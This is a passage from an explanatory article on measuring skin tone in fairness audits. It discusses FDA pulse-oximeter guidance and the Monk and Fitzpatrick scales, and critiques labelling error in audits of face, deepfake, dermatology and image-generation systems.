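The Rotterdam team also tried the grouping that the FDA proposes for testing pulse oximeters: tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Of the people in the middle group, 67.1% overlapped in measured pigmentation with the lighter group and 63.0% with the darker group, so at least 30% overlapped with both.

The grouping comes from the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. The old requirement, according to Monk's slides, was two people or 15% of the participants with dark skin, and the FDA had not defined "dark". Under the draft, a manufacturer would test at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each Monk group. At least half of the people in the darkest group would need an ITA of −50° or lower on the forehead. For a study of 150, that means at least 19 people. If only 7% of the available volunteers have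 skin that dark, as in San Francisco, the manufacturer would have to screen about 270 people to find them.

The FDA also wants devices to pass on both measures. When blood oxygen is above 85%, the average error may differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two Monk groups, and by less than 1.5 points across a 100° change in ITA at the sensor. (For lower oxygen levels, the limit is 3.5 points in both cases.)

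The second check matters because mislabelling can hide a gap. Suppose a device reads 2 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, but a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other. The group averages will differ by only 1.2 points, and the device could pass the Monk test. The ITA test doesn't depend on those labels, so it could still detect the gap. Developers of face detectors could use this design for any test where they can recruit people in person.

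Lipnick and several co-authors have called the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement (Medical Brief, *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency publishes documents on that list only if it has the resources.

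## Tests of AI systems by skin tone: Casual Conversations and other audits

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) set the pattern for later audits. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick type from the photograph. They then used the portraits to test three commercial systems that classify gender, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. For women with types IV to VI, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft's system, 34.5% for Face++'s and 34.7% for IBM's. For men with types I to III, no system had an error rate above 0.8%.

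Gender Shades merged the six Fitzpatrick types into two groups, lighter (I–III) and darker (IV–VI), because a label taken from a photograph can easily be one type off. After merging, such a mistake matters only at the border between types III and IV. Random mistakes there would make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap in error rates, so they can't explain why IBM's system misclassified the gender of 34.7% of darker women and 7.1% of lighter women.

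It is harder to tell whether skin tone caused the gap. The lighter group was mostly European and the darker group almost entirely African, and the European photographs tended to be better. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African members, whose photographs were good and consistent. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. But this check included only about 27 lighter women, so a true error rate as high as 10% could still have produced no errors among them. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker men, so dark skin alone can't explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

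### Casual Conversations

Facebook, now Meta, built a larger test set from people who had agreed to take part. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes 3,011 paid participants, filmed in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond as they chatted about various topics. The dataset has 45,186 videos, about 15 per person, each around a minute long. Participants stated their own age and gender, and videos shot in low light are marked. Because the dataset covers one country and is fairly small, Facebook limited it to evaluation and banned users from training models with its labels.

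Eight raters assigned the Fitzpatrick types from frames of each person's videos, which varied in lighting. Each vote counted as one point, or half a point if the rater was unsure, and the person was given the type with the most points. Suppose three raters confidently choose type IV, four choose type V but three of them are unsure, and one confidently chooses type VI. Type IV gets 3 points, type V gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and type VI gets 1. The person is labeled type IV, although five of the eight raters chose a darker type. Hazirbas and colleagues don't report how often the raters agreed, so it's unclear how many labels were this close.

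The Casual Conversations paper uses the Fitzpatrick scale, though it cites the finding by Howard and colleagues that the scale is unreliable and describes skin tone poorly. It justifies the choice mainly by the scale's common use for apparent skin tone. Google had not yet released the Monk scale. The paper rejects ethnicity as an alternative because a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one and raters may have unconscious biases.

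As a partial remedy, the Casual Conversations paper suggested grouping the six types into light (I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). Each group holds about a third of the participants, which makes comparisons more reliable, and users can still get the original types. But grouping can't add distinctions among darker skin tones that the scale lacks. It also puts type IV in the medium group, whereas *Gender Shades* counted it as darker.

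### The 2021 results

Almost half of the private test set for a Facebook contest in spotting deepfakes came from Casual Conversations. Hazirbas and colleagues matched 4,945 of those videos with their labels and compared the top five detectors by log-loss, a penalty based on the probability a detector gives to the right answer:

log-loss = −average of ln(probability given to the right answer)

The detectors were scored by log loss, where lower is better and a detector that always gave 50% would score 0.693. The contest winner scored 0.147 for Fitzpatrick type I and 0.265 for type VI, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 86% and 77% for the right answer.

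Four of the five detectors did worst on skin type VI, but the fifth did worst on type III (a loss of 0.226) and about equally badly on types II and VI. All five did better on type IV than on type II, so the losses don't rise steadily as skin gets darker. Skin tone may have affected the detectors, but Hazirbas and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that every detector did much worse on darker skin.

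Their table of "false negative ratios" covers real videos that a detector wrongly flagged as fake. The winning detector made 246 such errors, and 27.24% of them involved people of type VI. This figure is easy to misread as the share of real type VI videos that the detector flagged. Bright videos account for 84.55% of the same errors, because most of the videos were bright.

People with skin types V and VI make up about a third of the participants but account for about 48% of the winning detector's false flags. If they also appear in about a third of the real videos, the detector wrongly flagged them about 1.8 times as often as everyone else.

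The researchers also tested three programs that guess age and gender. The best of them, LightFace, had a gender precision of about 62% for type II and 42% for type VI. Its age precision was similar for the two types, at 55.5% and 52.6%.

The gender figures look odd. Random guessing between two genders would be right about half the time. LightFace's overall precision was 44%, yet its figures for the six skin types, weighted by group size, should average more than 50%, so the figures can't be simple shares of correct guesses. The researchers may have averaged precision over the gender categories, including "other", which programs of this kind never output. A program with 90% precision for both women and men would average 90% over two categories but 60% over three. About three participants chose "other", and if they were types V and VI, they could account for much of the gap.

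This is a guess, but it fits the results. LightFace's precision falls from 61.8% to 41.9% between types IV and V and hardly changes from V to VI, and the other two programs show a similar sudden drop. The 20-point gap is therefore weak evidence about skin tone until someone recalculates it.

Error rates can differ by skin tone even when skin tone isn't the cause. Liu, Zhang and colleagues transcribed the Casual Conversations videos and ran four speech recognisers on them (*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, 2021). One recogniser, trained on audiobooks, got 27.5% of words wrong for speakers with type I skin and 37.5% for those with type V. Skin tone has no effect on sound, so the gap must come from something associated with it, such as accent or speaking style. When Liu and colleagues trained two of the recognisers further on some of the transcripts, the error rates fell but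 the relative gaps between types didn't.

The deepfake results could have a similar explanation. Labelling error makes that explanation harder to rule out, because when skin tone labels are noisy, an analysis can wrongly attribute an effect of skin tone to race, as the simulation by Howard and colleagues showed, or to anything else correlated with skin tone.

### Meta changes scales

Meta was still using the Fitzpatrick labels in 2022, when *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues) proposed a test for harmful labels. The test uses about 3,000 faces from Casual Conversations and counts how often an image classifier puts a label such as "gorilla" or "prison" among its top five guesses for people of each skin type.

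In 2023 Meta began using the Monk scale in two datasets. One of them, Casual Conversations v2 by Porgali and colleagues, has about 5,600 people and 26,000 videos. It has nearly twice as many people as the first version, but an average of fewer than five videos per person instead of 15. Both versions also have labels for age, gender and lighting.

The second dataset, *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), labels 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs, each showing someone from one of 52 categories such as nurse, guitarist or skateboarder. The annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, which should reduce the effect of regional differences in labelling. Three annotators judged each person's skin, and each annotator had to choose at least two neighbouring Monk tones. For each person, the dataset records how often they chose each tone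 rather than a single tone.

Gustafson and colleagues then tested Faster R-CNN, a standard program that draws boxes around people. A box counted as a loose match if it overlapped the annotators' box by at least 50%, and as a close match at 75%.

| Monk tone | Share of people with this label | Loose matches | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 98.1% | 83.0% |
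| 7 | 18% | 98.2% | 82.2% |
| 9 | 6% | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 3% | 96.5% | 80.4% |

Even when loose matches counted, the program missed 3.5% of people with tone 10, more than twice the 1.6% it missed among people with tone 1. For most tones, the main difference was in how accurately it placed the box.

The true gap may be larger. A person counts under every tone that any annotator chose, so the percentages for the ten tones add up to about 270%. Neighbouring groups share many of the same people, which makes their results more alike. Also, 37% of people are labelled "unknown". If many of them are dark-skinned people in dim pictures, the table leaves out some of the hardest cases.

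The results again depended on more than skin tone. Among bald people, the program closely matched 87.8% of those with the three lightest tones and 77.5% of those with the three darkest. Among people with straight hair, it did slightly better on the darkest tones.

### Adding hue

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) tested what a light-to-dark scale misses by using software to measure hue angle as well as lightness from the pixels of faces. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of the faces were light and reddish and 6% were dark and yellowish.

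They also ran 22,500 pairs of faces through the algorithm that Twitter used to crop pictures. They estimated that it would keep a light face over a dark one 60.7% of the time and a reddish face over a yellowish one 58.3% of the time. A test based only on lightness would have missed the second bias. Their results for face recognition are less convincing. One program was 1.1 percentage points more accurate on reddish faces, but the test used only 1,000 pairs of photographs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

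In their best experiment, Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the skin in each celebrity photograph lighter, darker, redder or yellower, and then compared the results for the same face. This avoids labelling error almost entirely, because no labeller had to judge anyone's skin. When they made the skin redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on people who weren't smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. The generator can also alter other details, such as the background or the direction of someone's gaze. They reduced this problem by comparing the edited pictures with unedited copies from the same generator.

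### Merging types in dermatology

Merging skin types can also affect how well a model learns. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained models on 165 images each to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

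A model trained only on types I and II had an AUC of 0.87 on those types. A model trained on types I to IV together scored 0.84, a statistically significant drop. For types III and IV, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86, which was not significant.

Shah and colleagues take this as evidence for moving away from the Fitzpatrick scale, but the evidence is weak. Because every training set was the same size, the merged set had only about half as many images from each pair of types. The model may have done worse because it was trained on fewer relevant images rather than because the categories were coarser. The test set was also small, with only 50 images for each pair.

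The experiment also merged the lighter types, although critics usually say the scale is too coarse for darker skin. One of the two image collections grouped types V and VI together, so the researchers couldn't test whether separating them helps. They also didn't test the Monk scale. A model trained on equal numbers of images from all three pairs of types did best on types V and VI, with an AUC of 0.93.

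### Automatic Monk labels

Human labels are expensive, so some auditors want software to assign skin tones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* labelled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people to train such software. One person labelled everyone, and two others checked 1,000 people. The labellers chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

The resulting program, SkinToneNet, matched the human label exactly for 43% of the team's own test images and came within one tone for 87%. It did about as well on MST-E, the Google Research image set with Monk's own labels (40% and 86%). It came within one tone for only 70% of FACET and 71% of Casual Conversations v2. Random guessing would come within one tone 28% of the time.

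The program can score much higher if the same people appear in both the training and the test photographs. Its balanced accuracy, which gives every tone equal weight, was 90.5% in that set-up, but the same version scored 35.6% on photographs of new people. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals. A buyer who sees an accuracy above 90% should first ask how the developers divided the photographs.

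The team used SkinToneNet to audit popular face datasets and found few people with tones 6 to 10. It is believable that these tones are scarce, but errors of this size make it hard to estimate a rare group's share. Suppose 5% of the faces in a dataset are very dark, and a program recognises 80% of them but wrongly puts 5% of the other faces in the same group. It will classify 8.75% of all the faces as very dark, and more than half of those classifications will be wrong.

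The same errors would cause a fairness test to understate a gap. If a face detector misses 10% of very dark faces and 2% of others, the true gap is 8 percentage points, but a tester using these labels would measure about 3.6.

Automatic labels could also create a gap. SkinToneNet worked better with the whole photograph than with the skin alone, which the team attributes to clues about the lighting. But the photograph also shows facial features linked to race. If SkinToneNet uses them, it could repeat the human tendency to see Black people as darker than White people with the same measured skin tone.

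### Image generators

Audits of image generators examine what kinds of people a system depicts when the user doesn't specify. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* covers 3,200 images that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 made from four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified about 96% of the people as white. It also measured their skin colour and matched it to the nearest colour on each scale.

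For the prompt "a person", GPT's images had an average Monk tone of 3.5 and Gemini's averaged 5.1. On the Fitzpatrick colours, 94% of GPT's images and 28% of Gemini's were types I or II.

Gemini's average tone of 5.1 out of 10 is quite compatible with a set of mostly white people, even though it sounds like medium brown skin. The gap in lightness between Monk's fifth and sixth tones is so wide that even a fair face with an L* of 70 is closest in lightness to tone 5.

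Makeup may explain part of the difference between the generators. Across all four prompts, the software classified 94% of Gemini's people as female, compared with 29% of GPT's. The women often wore blush and warm-toned makeup, which raised their measured Monk tones.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the people in generated images with US census data. They had each of three generators make 100 images from each of 150 prompts based on occupations, places and surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 people whom software classified as Black in 15,000 images. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, Imagen's share was lower than the census share.

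Mucher and colleagues measured skin colour directly because they found neighbouring Monk tones hard to tell apart by colour sampling. Among generated people classified as Black, the average lightness (L*) was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 for Imagen. This gap of 18.6 points is no larger than the one Cook and colleagues found between two cameras photographing the same people, so a difference in lighting could produce most of it. Nobody can check a generated person's skin with a colour meter, so the result is better evidence of how dark the faces look than of the skin tone they are supposed to have.

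The shortage of Black people in Imagen's output is harder to blame on labelling errors. The race labels came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with two human raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.72 compared with 0.79). Agreement was much lower for Hispanic people, at 0.46, and most of the disagreements were about whether someone was Hispanic or white. Those errors could substantially change the Hispanic and white totals but would have little effect on the Black total.
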